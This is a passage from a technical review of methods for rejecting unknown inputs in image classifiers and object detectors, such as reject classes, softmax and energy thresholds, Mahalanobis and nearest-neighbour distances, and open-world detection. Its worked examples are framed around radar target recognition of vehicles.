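In the first experiment, the known classes were the ten handwritten digits of the MNIST collection, and the training negatives were handwritten Latin letters from NIST, the US standards institute. The network had only two features, so that the researchers could plot them. They tested it on three sets of unseen negatives: 10,032 characters from Devanagari (the script used for Hindi and Nepali), 18,724 characters from NotMNIST, and 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10.

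They compared four methods. One was a threshold on the softmax of a network trained without negatives, and the other three used the letters. For two false alarm rates, the table gives the share of digits that each method accepted and named correctly.

| Unseen negatives | False alarm rate | Softmax threshold | Reject class | Entropic Open-Set | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari | 0.1% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 87.5% | 91.1% |
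| Devanagari | 1% | 7.8% | 75.3% | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| NotMNIST | 0.1% | 34.0% | 71.8% | 85.8% | 89.7% |
| NotMNIST | 1% | 49.5% | 90.7% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.1% | 86.2% | 95.5% | 97.9% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1% | 92.9% | 97.3% | 98.0% | 97.9% |

These results contradict the strongest version of the coverage argument, in which a reject class learns only the negatives it has seen. The network was trained with letters as negatives and had never seen Devanagari or photographs, but its reject class handled them far better than a plain threshold did. On photographs, it did almost as well as the new losses.

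The results do support a weaker version of the claim. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, meaning about ten Devanagari characters were accepted as digits, the network with the reject class missed more than half of the digits. At 0.01%, or a single character, it missed all of them, while the Objectosphere network still named 73.5% correctly.

All three methods used the same letters as negatives, so the choice of negatives can't explain the gap between them. The gap fits the objection to a single region, but a network with two features is an extreme test of that objection, because such a network has little room for the unknowns.

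### A less clear ranking on photographs

In their second experiment, Dhamija and colleagues trained a larger network, with 1,024 features, on the ten CIFAR-10 categories as known classes. They split the broad groups of CIFAR-100 classes in half, using one half as training negatives and keeping the other for testing. They also tested on house numbers.

| Unseen negatives | False alarm rate | Softmax threshold | Reject class | Entropic Open-Set | Objectosphere | Scaled Objectosphere |
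|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.1% | 29.5% | 30.2% | 23.4% | 33.9% | 39.0% |
| House numbers | 1% | 46.0% | 48.0% | 42.8% | 50.7% | 54.5% |
| Other half of CIFAR-100 | 0.1% | 7.1% | 16.0% | 17.8% | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Other half of CIFAR-100 | 1% | 23.4% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 36.0% | 43.3% |

The new losses no longer have a large advantage. On house numbers, the Entropic Open-Set loss did worse than a plain threshold with no negatives. On the held-out half of CIFAR-100, the reject class was within two points of both new losses at a false alarm rate of 1%. The 0.1% row for that set depends on four or five images. Scaling by length gave the best result in every row, but most of that gain came from the scoring rule rather than the loss. The paper gives a single figure for each method, and the researchers mention that with some random starting weights in the digit experiment, the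 Entropic Open-Set loss matched or beat the Objectosphere loss.

The second table is therefore weak evidence against an extra output, and later work by Thulasidasan and by Bitterwolf, which trained more carefully, found that the reject class matched or beat outlier exposure. The table is better evidence about coverage, because training with animals and household objects as negatives improved rejection of other everyday things by 11 points at the 1% rate, but improved rejection of house numbers by only 2.

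### Photographs do not protect against letters

In the digit experiment, training with letters as negatives protected the network against photographs, but training with CIFAR photographs did not make it robust against letters. Dhamija and colleagues attribute this to photographs being distinctly different from digits, while letters have very similar attributes. They report the failure in their discussion without giving a false alarm rate.

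Suppose a recogniser uses a single feature, with targets at 3 and its only training negatives at −30. If the boundary is midway between them, at −13.5, the recogniser wrongly accepts a negative close to the targets, at 0. If the training negatives are at 0 instead, the midway boundary is at 1.5, and the recogniser rejects both the near negative and anything at −30.

For a target recogniser, chips of grass and forest canopy correspond to the photographs, and civilian lorries and wrecks correspond to the letters. Empty scenes are easy to collect, but they probably don't deserve most of the effort, because how well a recogniser rejects grass is little guide to how well it rejects lorries. Near negatives don't give complete protection either. The crane at (10, 8) is far from the targets, but on the opposite side from the training negatives, so moving those negatives from −3 to 0 would not have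 changed its label.

In *BackMix*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) found a similar dependence on the choice of negatives, with larger networks. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers by outlier exposure with four sets of negatives and tested them on CIFAR-100, a near test.

| Training negatives | AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% detection | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 40.3% | 95.8% |
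| Textures | 77.4% | 68.6% | 76.1% |
| Indoor and outdoor scenes | 77.3% | 66.6% | 81.1% |
| Flowers | 77.6% | 65.2% | 79.7% |
| Tiny Images | 92.6% | 23.2% | 95.4% |

Only Tiny Images, the pool from which CIFAR was drawn, improved on using no negatives. The other three sets made rejection much worse, whereas the coverage argument predicts only that unsuitable negatives won't help. A fault in training probably caused the classifier to lose 15 to 20 points of accuracy on its own classes, and may also explain the worse rejection. Bitterwolf and colleagues saw no such loss of accuracy with a reject class. The ranking of the negative sets is therefore more reliable than the size of the harm.

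### What theory can guarantee

The experiments don't settle whether a better algorithm could reject every unseen kind of non-target. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask when an algorithm trained only on targets can learn to reject everything else. They call the task learnable if the algorithm's error approaches that of the best available rule as the number of training targets grows. This must hold for every combination of targets and non-targets that the designer wants to allow for, and for every proportion of non-targets, because the algorithm can't know the proportion in advance.

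They prove that learnability requires

inf R_α = (1 − α) · inf R_in + α · inf R_out

where α is the share of non-targets, R_in is the error on targets, R_out is the error on non-targets, R_α is the combined error, and "inf" means the lowest value that any available rule can reach. In words, a single rule must come as close as one likes to the best error on targets and the best error on non-targets at once.

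Suppose a recogniser has one target type. A rule that accepts everything makes no errors on targets, and a rule that rejects everything makes none on non-targets, so the right-hand side is zero. Suppose also that 20% of target chips and 20% of non-target chips show objects under tarpaulins that look identical, and that all other chips are easy. Accepting the tarpaulins gives a combined error of 0.2α, and rejecting them gives 0.2(1 − α). Either way the left-hand side is above zero, so the condition fails. The better choice depends on α, and a recogniser trained only on targets has no information about α or about whether non-targets ever appear under tarpaulins.

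Fang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can succeed if it must allow for every possible combination of target and non-target data. Even when they rule out overlap, so that no image could come from both a target and a non-target, ordinary networks still cannot learn the task unless the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but this doesn't help in practice. A chip of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take about 10^9864 forms. An algorithm could meet the guarantee by accepting only exact copies of its training chips, but it would need an impractically large number of them.

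The theory is more encouraging about far negatives. If a minimum distance separates them from targets, the task is learnable with a suitable network, under some further conditions. Near negatives may overlap with targets, and Fang and colleagues consider it an open theoretical question when rejecting them is feasible. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, give a partly positive reply. They distinguish uniform learnability, which Fang and colleagues had studied, from non-uniform learnability. With uniform learnability, a designer can state in advance how many training targets will be enough for a given accuracy in any situation. With non-uniform learnability, in each situation some finite number is enough, but it depends on the situation and nobody can state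 it in advance.

Even the weaker guarantee is impossible if we assume only that targets and non-targets never coincide. The proof uses rules that each accept every point on a line segment except one, and no finite sample of targets shows which point to leave out. This also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that, when a perfect rule exists, it is enough for the available rules to have finite complexity in the usual learning-theory sense. For any algorithm, there is a situation where the expected error is at least α(1 − α), where α is the fraction of inputs that are non-targets. This bound is 25% when half the inputs are non-targets.

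With stronger assumptions, several of the negative results become positive:

| Assumption | Is some finite number of targets enough? | Can the designer state the number in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Targets and non-targets never coincide | No | No |
| A known minimum gap separates them | Yes | Yes, if the target region has a known maximum size |
| They never coincide, and the density of one of them changes smoothly, within a known limit | Yes | Yes, if the target region has a known maximum size |
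| They never coincide, and the targets occupy a convex region (two or more features) | No | No |
| As in the previous row, and the targets have an ordinary density, with none concentrated on the region's edge | Yes | No |

When the gap τ between targets and non-targets is known, a recogniser can accept anything within τ of a training target and reject the rest. This rule never accepts a non-target, and it accepts more of the targets as the training set grows. With a gap of 2, it would reject the crane.

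A target recogniser easily satisfies the size condition, because pixel brightness has a maximum. The assumption of a known gap is much harder to justify. Nobody knows the distance between a T-72 and the most similar object a radar will ever encounter, and that distance depends on the sensor, as Novak's results for the Humvee at two resolutions suggest. There may be no gap at all between a wrecked T-72 and a working one. The number of training targets is also a problem, because the balls of radius τ must cover the whole target region. If that region is ten gaps wide, covering it takes on the order of a hundred balls with two features and ten billion with ten features.

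Neither paper allows training negatives, so neither directly covers a reject class. Fang and colleagues note that methods with negatives perform much better, but consider it a strong assumption that negatives will be available. Their pessimistic result still extends to the reject class in the worst case for unseen kinds. If the non-targets in the field could be anything, a fixed set of training negatives is not guaranteed to carry any information about them, and an algorithm without negatives could invent the same set. Training negatives improve the guarantee only if the designer assumes some relation between the kinds in the training set and the kinds in the field. That assumption is reasonable for clutter from similar terrain recorded by the same radar, but much harder to defend for a vehicle that nobody has photographed.

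## Rejecting by threshold or by distance from known targets

If nobody can list the non-targets, a designer can set the rejection threshold from target data alone, for example at a level that 95% of target chips pass. Most methods of this kind work on an already trained classifier, and a new kind of clutter requires no new training data.

Softmax thresholding and energy methods apply a limit to the classifier's output scores, while OpenMax, Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour methods apply it to a chip's distance from the training targets.

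### A threshold on the highest softmax probability

The simplest rule is to

accept x if maxₖ pₖ(x) > τ

and reject it otherwise, where τ is the threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested it on images, text and speech. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average probability of 91%, which is absurd as a measure of confidence. But real digits usually got higher probabilities still, so the AUROC was 90%. A CIFAR-10 classifier reached 95% against photographs of scenes.

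The rule did worse on near negatives. With a classifier of posts from 15 online newsgroups, it scored 75% against posts from five other newsgroups. It scored only 61% against weblogs with a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text.

No threshold τ can accept a target while rejecting a non-target that gets a higher probability. The T-72 in the first section had scores of 2, 1 and 0, which gave it a highest probability of 67%. The boulder's scores of −6, −8 and −9 gave it 84%, so any threshold that accepts the tank also accepts the boulder.

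### Energy

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a number that keeps the overall level of the scores:

energy score = log Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The recogniser accepts x if this score exceeds a threshold set on known data. The energy is the negative of the score, so known inputs have low energy. The T-72 scores 2.4 and the boulder −5.8, so a threshold of zero separates them.

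The two rules are closely related, because

log maxₖ pₖ = maxₖ sₖ − energy score

The log of the softmax probability is the top score minus the energy score. Both scores tend to be high for known inputs, so the subtraction removes much of the difference between known and unknown inputs. In one example from the paper, a known CIFAR-10 image and an unknown image of a house number got softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

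Over six sets of unknown images, energy cut the average false alarm rate at 95% detection from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose by only one point, to 91.9%, and on photographs of textures it fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. The researchers then trained the same network for ten more rounds with Tiny Images as negatives, using a loss that pushed the energies of known and unknown images apart, and the false alarm rate fell to 3.3%. This result counts against doing without negatives, although the ones used here came from the same source as the known images.

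Liu, Owens and colleagues argue that energy has a better theoretical basis than softmax because it reflects how common an input is in the training data. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because adding the same amount to all of a chip's scores raises its energy score by that amount but leaves its softmax probabilities, and therefore the training loss, unchanged. Useful differences in energy often appear in practice, but as a by-product of training.

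*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) relies on another such regularity. In a large image model, images of known types tended to have a higher top score, and unknown images had higher scores for the remaining types. The paper therefore subtracts the average of the remaining scores from the top one. This gives 1.5 for the T-72 and 2.5 for the boulder. Like softmax, the rule fails on that pair because it uses only differences between scores.

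### Why confidence can rise far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the structure of most networks leads to very high confidence on inputs unlike their training data. A ReLU is a unit that passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of these units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every output score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

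A straight line leading away from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. From then on, each score changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the fastest-rising score and the others grows without limit. With two types, the softmax probability of the higher-scoring type is 73% when the gap is 1, 99.3% when it is 5 and 99.995% when it is 10. The probability approaches 100% in almost every direction, provided that no two types have identical weights in any region.

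A threshold on the softmax can't catch such inputs. Hein and colleagues add that a reject option won't help either. An ordinary reject class is one more score of the same form, so it is the highest score only in some directions. The energy score has the same weakness wherever the highest class score is rising. In the two-feature example from the previous section, the target score is x, so the crane at (10, 8) gets a higher energy score than a typical target at (3, 0).

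The theorem needs inputs that can grow indefinitely, but pixel brightness has a maximum, so it doesn't directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. It explains why overconfidence is common but doesn't show that a network will be overconfident on any particular radar chip.

Radial basis function networks behave differently. Each training example makes a contribution to the scores that shrinks with distance, so far from all the examples the scores approach zero and every type gets about the same probability. The paper gives a formula for how far is far enough. With ten types and plausible settings (γ = 1 for the width of each example's contribution and α = 100 for the largest total difference between two types' weights), every probability is within one percentage point of 10% once an input is 2.7 units from the nearest example.

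A reject class can also be built to behave this way. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class designed so that its score dominates those of the known classes far from the training data. If the reject score in the two-feature example were, say, (x² + y²)/10, a typical target would score 3 as a target and 0.9 as a reject, and would be accepted with a probability of 89%. The crane would score 10 as a target and 16.4 as a reject, and would be rejected with a probability of 99.8%.

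### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, argue that a softmax threshold rejects uncertain inputs, which are not the same as unknown ones. Their method, OpenMax, estimates the probability that an input is unknown from its distance to the known classes:

1. For each type k, average the score vectors of the training images that the classifier names correctly. This gives a mean vector μₖ.
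2. Measure the distance from each of those images to μₖ, and fit a Weibull distribution, a curve often used for extreme values, to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the largest 20.
3. For a new image at distance d from μₖ, compute the probability that it is an outlier for type k: Wₖ(d) = 1 − exp(−[(d − τₖ)/λₖ]^κₖ). The fit supplies τₖ, λₖ and κₖ.
4. Take the share Wₖ away from the type's score and add it to a new "unknown" score. The method does this for the ten highest-scoring types, with less weight for lower-ranked ones.
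5. Apply the softmax to all the scores, including the new one. Reject the image if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold ε.

(The algorithm as printed has the exponential where the text calls for the Weibull probability, and the steps above follow the text.)

Suppose a chip scores 8 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for howitzer, and for simplicity that only the tank score is adjusted. If the chip is far enough from the average tank that W is 95%, the tank score falls to 0.4 and the unknown score is 7.6. The unknown class then has a probability of 99.4%, so the chip is rejected. If W is 10%, the tank score is 7.2 and the unknown score is 0.8, which gives the tank a probability of 99.1%. A plain softmax would give the tank 99.7% in both cases.

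Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a network trained to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The test set had 50,000 images from those categories, 15,000 from 360 other categories and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are artificial patterns designed to get high confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than the best softmax threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points.

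They also proved that OpenMax limits open space risk, the previous section's measure of how much unfamiliar territory a recogniser labels as target. The limit applies to the space of output scores, which may omit relevant information. In the two-feature example, the scores depend only on x, so OpenMax would reject the crane, whose score is far from the typical 3, but accept an object at (3, 8), whose score is exactly 3.

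According to the paper, OpenMax is also unlikely to reject an unknown class that differs only slightly from a known one, such as another species of shark. The researchers also suggest choosing the method's settings with a sample of unknown images as well as training images. A designer who does that still needs negatives and has to decide which ones to use.

### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure distance one step earlier in the network, in the feature vector z. They assume that the features of each type follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with its own mean μₖ and a covariance matrix Σ that all types share. The matrix records how much each feature varies and how features vary together. The rule is

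accept x if minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ) < τ

If the features are uncorrelated, the expression adds up the squared distance along each feature, measured in that feature's standard deviations. A distance of 2 units contributes 16 along a feature with a standard deviation of 0.5, but only 1 along a feature with a standard deviation of 2.

For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested against house numbers, with 95% of known images accepted, the false alarm rate was 67.5% for a softmax threshold and 45.5% for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis rate fell to 3.6% when the researchers also altered each image slightly before measuring it and combined distances from several layers. They set the layer weights by training a small classifier on validation samples, and report that the method still works when tuned without samples of the unknown class. In the comparison by Thulasidasan and colleagues, however,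 the Mahalanobis detector did worse than a reject class on every test set used for both methods.

Lee and colleagues can also add a vehicle to the target list without retraining the network, by computing the mean of the vehicle's feature vectors and updating the covariance.

### Mean distance plus three standard deviations

Every distance rule needs a limit. Liu, Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics*, give a simple recipe in a system that identifies drones from their radio signals. They compute the Mahalanobis distance of each training signal from the mean of its class, this time with a separate covariance matrix for each class, and set

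τₖ = mean distance + 3 × standard deviation of the distances

The system assigns a signal to the nearest class if its distance is below that class's limit, and otherwise treats it as an unknown drone. The researchers describe this limit as a 99.7% confidence boundary, assuming the distances are approximately normally distributed. They trained the system on 18 types of drone, tested it on six others, and report that it successfully rejected the unknown drones.

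In the two-feature example, the targets form a round cluster around (3, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. Their distances from the centre average 1.25, with a standard deviation of 0.66, so the limit is 1.25 + 3 × 0.66, or 3.22. The rule easily rejects the crane, which is 10.6 units away, and also rejects the object at (3, 8).

The distances are not normally distributed, though, because they can't be negative and have a longer tail on the high side. If they were normal, only 0.13% of targets would lie above the limit (the rest of the usual 0.3% would be unusually close to the mean, which does no harm). With two normally distributed features, the true figure is 0.56%, about four times as many. The difference hardly matters in practice, and with 64 such features the figure drops to 0.19%.

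A more serious error can arise because the mean, the covariance and the limit all come from the same training examples. The covariance matrix fits those examples too closely, so new examples of the same class look farther away. Suppose a class has 64 exactly normally distributed features and 200 training chips. The training distances average 7.96 with a standard deviation of 0.58, which gives a limit of 9.70. But a new chip of the same vehicle typically has a distance of about 9.7, so the rule rejects about half of them. With 1,000 training chips it would reject about 1%. The 99.7% figure therefore depends more on the amount of data than on the shape of the distribution. A shared covariance matrix, as in Lee's method, reduces the problem because it is estimated from examples of all the types.

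Real features also depart from the normal model. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) finds that the lengths of real feature vectors don't match those the fitted Gaussians would produce, and that variation in length makes Mahalanobis-based rejection worse. Liu, Meer and colleagues write that their approximation needs further study in more complex radio environments. The simplest fix is to set the distance limit so that 95% or 99% of target chips kept out of training fall within it. This doesn't assume normality, but it does assume that targets in the field look like those chips.

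### Nearest-neighbour distance

A mean and a covariance matrix describe a cluster poorly if its shape is far from an ellipsoid. A tank's radar image changes with the viewing angle, so its feature vectors might form a ring. The mean would then lie in the empty middle, and an object whose feature vector fell there would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero, although no tank's feature vector was nearby.

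*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids the problem by comparing a chip with the training examples themselves. The rule is

accept x if rₖ(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖ ≤ λ

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training vector (k here counts neighbours, not types) and λ is the limit. An object in the middle of a ring with a radius of 5 has a distance of about 5 and is probably rejected. Using the k-th neighbour instead of the very nearest means that a single mislabelled training chip doesn't open a hole in the rule. The price is that the recogniser has to store and search the training vectors. With k set to 1, this is the rule for which Garov and Chaudhuri proved a guarantee when the gap between targets and non-targets is known.

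The paper first divides every feature vector by its length, leaving only its direction. This removes the variation in length that causes problems for the Mahalanobis method, but it makes the acceptance region unbounded again. An object at (30, 0) has the same direction as a target at (3, 0), so it gets the same distance. Bendale and Boult had raised this objection to measuring angles alone. Length can also be informative, since Dhamija and colleagues found that unknown inputs tended to have much shorter vectors than known ones. Whether to normalise therefore has to be tested for each sensor and network.

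### A confuser inside the cluster

Suppose a civilian lorry has features (3.5, 0.5). It is 0.71 units from the centre of the targets, well inside the limit of 3.22, so the rule accepts it as a target. A tighter limit would not help, because any limit that excluded the lorry would also exclude the 78% or so of real targets that are farther from the centre.

Training negatives could exclude such a lorry. Suppose the designer has images of many of these lorries, their features form a tight cluster around (3.5, 0.5) with a standard deviation of 0.2, and lorries and targets are equally common. The quantity t, the probability that a chip is a target rather than a training negative, is then only 3% at the centre of the cluster. A network flexible enough to learn t would reject a small area inside the target region, losing about 10% of real targets. The method works because the lorries' features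 are packed more tightly than the targets'. If both were spread in exactly the same way, neither method could tell them apart.

Distance rules can't learn to make that hole, because nothing about the targets shows that it should be there. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that out-of-distribution detectors in general test whether an input has unusual features or uncertain scores, which is different from testing whether it belongs to a new class. Some errors therefore remain however well the designer sets the threshold. The paper adds that only a few features are useful for separating known from unknown inputs, and that a network usually can't learn which ones without seeing examples of unknown inputs.

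Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, likewise conclude that methods based on distance to a cluster or a typical example struggle when unknown inputs overlap with known classes. They instead add random noise to the network's weights and measure how much its predictions change. But they chose the settings on validation data that included a fifth of the samples from the unknown classes, so their method also relies on some negatives.

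### Near unknowns accepted with high confidence

*Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) measures this weakness most directly. It counts how many unknown images each method accepted among those to which a classifier gave a probability of at least 90%. An operator is least likely to question these errors.

The experiments used three collections of photographs in which the unknown classes closely resemble the known ones. CUB has 100 known and 100 unknown bird species, and FGVC-Aircraft has 50 known and 50 unknown aircraft variants. The third collection, a difficult subset of ImageNet, has 500 known classes and 49,000 unknown images. The features came from DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision network.

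Better features did not solve the problem. On the aircraft, replacing an older network with DINOv2 raised the share of known aircraft that a softmax threshold accepted and named correctly from 10% to 50%. But the share of high-confidence unknowns that it accepted also rose, from 48% to 87%. Nearest-neighbour distance accepted 61% of the high-confidence birds and 90% of the high-confidence aircraft while rejecting about 5% of known images. (The paper computes confidence differently for this method, so the comparison with softmax is rough.)

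Their own method, EGUR-A, tests whether the particular class that the classifier proposes has enough support. It makes four checks:

- The image must be close to its nearest neighbours in the proposed class, with a separate distance limit for each class.
- It must be closer to the proposed class than to any other.
- Most of its nearest neighbours must belong to the proposed class.
- It must be clearly nearer to the mean of the proposed class than to the next-nearest mean.

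The method scores each check from 0 to 1 and keeps the lowest score, so a good result on one check can't make up for a bad one on another. The local risk is 1 minus that score. EGUR-A then combines it with a residual risk, which measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the directions in which known images vary:

risk = α × local risk + (1 − α) × residual risk

It accepts the image if the risk is below a limit set on known data. The next table compares the methods, with each method's limit set to reject the same share of known images. ViM is an earlier method based on the residual. The last four columns give the share of high-confidence unknowns that each method accepts.

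| Dataset | Known images rejected | Softmax threshold | Energy | ViM | EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41.1% | 26.1% | 33.3% | 24.6% | 19.8% |
| Aircraft | 69.8% | 32.6% | 46.6% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet, hard unknowns | 23.8% | 84.7% | 44.1% | 36.0% | 33.6% |

EGUR-A has the lowest figure on each dataset, but on the aircraft it rejects 70% of the known images and correctly identifies only 27%. Its lead over ViM is small except on the birds, and ViM accepts slightly fewer unknowns overall on the other two datasets. On ImageNet, the residual alone did slightly better than the full method, at 32.3%.

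Chen and colleagues choose α without unknown images, by finding the value that works best on known images and moving it one step towards the residual. However, they justify that fixed step with results on the unknown images, where the uncorrected value did worse on the aircraft and on ImageNet. They did check the rule on a fourth collection, of cars, that they had not used to design it. They say the method can't separate unknowns that completely overlap with known classes in the features. The lorry at (3.5, 0.5) is such an unknown if its cluster is as wide as the targets'. They suggest training with near negatives to complement the method.

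### The defence of a bounded region

Defenders of distance rules can concede all this and still prefer them, because their false acceptances are confined to a limited region. In the two-feature example, the three-sigma rule accepts a disc with an area of 33 square units, while the classifier with a reject class accepts an unbounded half of the plane. The distance rule wrongly accepts a new kind of object only if its features are like a target's, whereas the classifier with a reject class accepts any object on the target side of a boundary that depends on which negatives were used in training.

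The results on far negatives fit this argument. EGUR-A, which includes a nearest-neighbour test, accepted none of the texture photographs that Chen and colleagues used as a check on far unknowns, whether the known classes were birds or aircraft. A distance rule can also reject vectors for being too short or too long, which matters because many unknown inputs produce short ones. The designer doesn't need to have foreseen the objects in either case.

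A bounded region can still admit strange objects, because it is bounded in the space of features and not in the space of images. Training keeps the features that separate known targets from one another, and it may discard the ones that would reveal a strange object. If the network in the example had kept only x, the object at (3, 8) would sit exactly at the centre of the targets, and no distance limit could exclude it. The protection from a bounded region therefore depends on whether the network's features still capture what is odd about an object it was never trained to notice.

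## Keeping clutter and unknown objects apart

A reject class, a score threshold and a distance rule should each reject both a patch of grass and an armoured vehicle of a type missing from training, so the operator sees neither. The operator has no use for the grass, but the vehicle may be the most important thing in the scene.

Some researchers blame the single output, which has to cover both clutter and unknown objects. Suppose a recogniser could separately estimate how likely a chip is to contain a distinct object and how likely that object is to be of a listed type. A single reject output gives only the probability that the chip contains either no distinct object or one of an unlisted type. The figures below are hypothetical.

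| Chip | Contains an object | Listed type, if it is an object | Reject probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 | 98% | 97% | 5% |
| New armoured vehicle | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Grass | 2% | 50% | 99% |

The last column barely separates the new vehicle from the grass, but the first separates them easily. Real detectors show the same pattern. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) reports that a detector's classification confidence separated unknown objects from background by only 0.126, while an objectness score, which estimates whether a region contains an object of any kind, separated them by 0.538.

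Ordinary training data make the confusion worse. Everything outside the boxes in a detector's training images counts as a non-target, so the detector learns to treat objects that aren't on its target list as background. Joseph, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Open World Object Detection*, consider this the main reason methods for rejecting unknown images don't transfer easily to detectors.

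Standard measures can hide a detector's failure to notice unknown objects. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) describes two errors a detector can make with an unknown object: giving it a known label or ignoring it. One common measure counts only the first error. Fontanel, Tarantino and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection*, point out that a detector would get a perfect score on this measure by calling every unknown object background. Their example is a self-driving car, trained in a city, that meets a wild animal on a country road and treats it as background.

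A separate "unknown" output isn't always worth having. *OSR-ViT* (Inkawhich, Inkawhich et al., 2024) contrasts a security system, which should find people and cars and ignore the rest, with a household robot, which has to deal with rare and unexpected objects. A target recogniser falls between the two, because its operator would want to hear about a new armoured vehicle but probably not about every tractor.

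### A general label above the specific one

One solution is to add a general label to the specific ones, so that the recogniser can report a vehicle it can't name. Meucci, Ghio and colleagues tried this with YOLO, a widely used object detector, in *Radar target recognition based on open set YOLO* (NATO, 2022). They put the label "Vehicle" above the specific types and treated contradictory labels as a sign of an unknown object. They trained the detector on five MSTAR vehicles and tested it on two others and on SLICY, the machined test object.

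The paper describes two existing approaches to unknown targets, developing a new classifier and using a background class. It proposes processing the output of an ordinary detector instead, which is attractive because a user can keep a recogniser that already works.

This design doesn't need images of the unknown vehicles, but it needs enough kinds of known vehicle for the "Vehicle" label to cover more than the five it was trained on. The objection that a class covers only the examples it was shown therefore now applies to the general label. Three unseen objects are too few to show how far that label extends, and one of them, SLICY, isn't a vehicle.

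Zhang, Lu and Betz (2025), in *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection*, tested general labels on many more classes. Their detector, BOUND, arranges its classes in a tree, with labels such as "Land Vehicle" above specific classes. During training, an annotated object counts as a positive example of its own class and of every label above it. A region without an annotation counts as a negative example of every specific class, but BOUND doesn't penalise the general labels there. An unannotated excavator can therefore score highly as a land vehicle, and in one of the paper's examples BOUND gives an unknown excavator that label.

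The score for a specific class also depends on the label above it:

ỹ = y_class × (y_parent)^α

Here y_class and y_parent are the network's separate scores, and the network learns α for each class during training. If "T-72" scores 80% but "Vehicle" scores only 10%, the combined score is 8% with α at 1 and 25% with α at 0.5. A smaller α suits a class that looks unlike others in its group, such as a penguin among birds.

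The next table shows how BOUND did on objects from classes absent from training. The first two rows use photographs from PASCAL and COCO, and the others use LVIS, which has about 1,200 classes.

| Known and unknown classes | Unknown objects found | Share of those given the right general label |
|---|---|---|
| Spread fairly evenly across groups | 20.9% | 29.9% |
| Similar classes kept together | 22.6% | 5.0% |
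| Random split, three-level tree | 26.8% | 79.5% |
| Random split, five-level tree | 26.3% | 38.1% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the 5% to a lack of examples for some general labels. If all the known classes are animals, the detector can't learn the label "Food", so it labels an unknown apple arbitrarily. A target recogniser trained only on ground vehicles would have the same problem with a helicopter.

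BOUND also missed about three-quarters of the unknown objects in every test. The researchers think this is a fundamental limit of learning from images alone, because a detector learns what an object is mainly from the known classes and so tends to miss objects that look very different from them. If so, a detector trained on tanks is more likely to find a new type of tank than a radar mast.

### An unknown class learned from the background

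Unannotated objects can also be used to train an explicit "unknown" class, as Fontanel and colleagues did with a method called UNKAD. It builds on Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector. A region proposal network first suggests boxes that might contain an object and gives each an objectness score, and a classifier then labels the contents.

UNKAD first trains the proposal network on the annotated objects. It then looks for other regions with an objectness score above

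τ = μ + σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for regions that match annotated objects. If those scores were normally distributed, only about one in six annotated objects would pass, so the method picks out only the most object-like regions. It labels them "unknown" if they don't overlap much with any annotated object, trains the classifier with the extra class, and repeats both steps.

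At run time, a region is labelled unknown if the "unknown" class scores highest. It is also labelled unknown if "background" scores highest but the region's objectness is above τ, which keeps some objects from being classed as background.

The researchers trained the detector on the 20 PASCAL classes and tested it on images that included 4,952 COCO pictures containing no objects from those classes.

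| Method | Unknown objects found | Share of "unknown" boxes that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold, ordinary training | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Softmax threshold, UNKAD training | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| UNKAD's unknown class | 5.2% | 2.8% |

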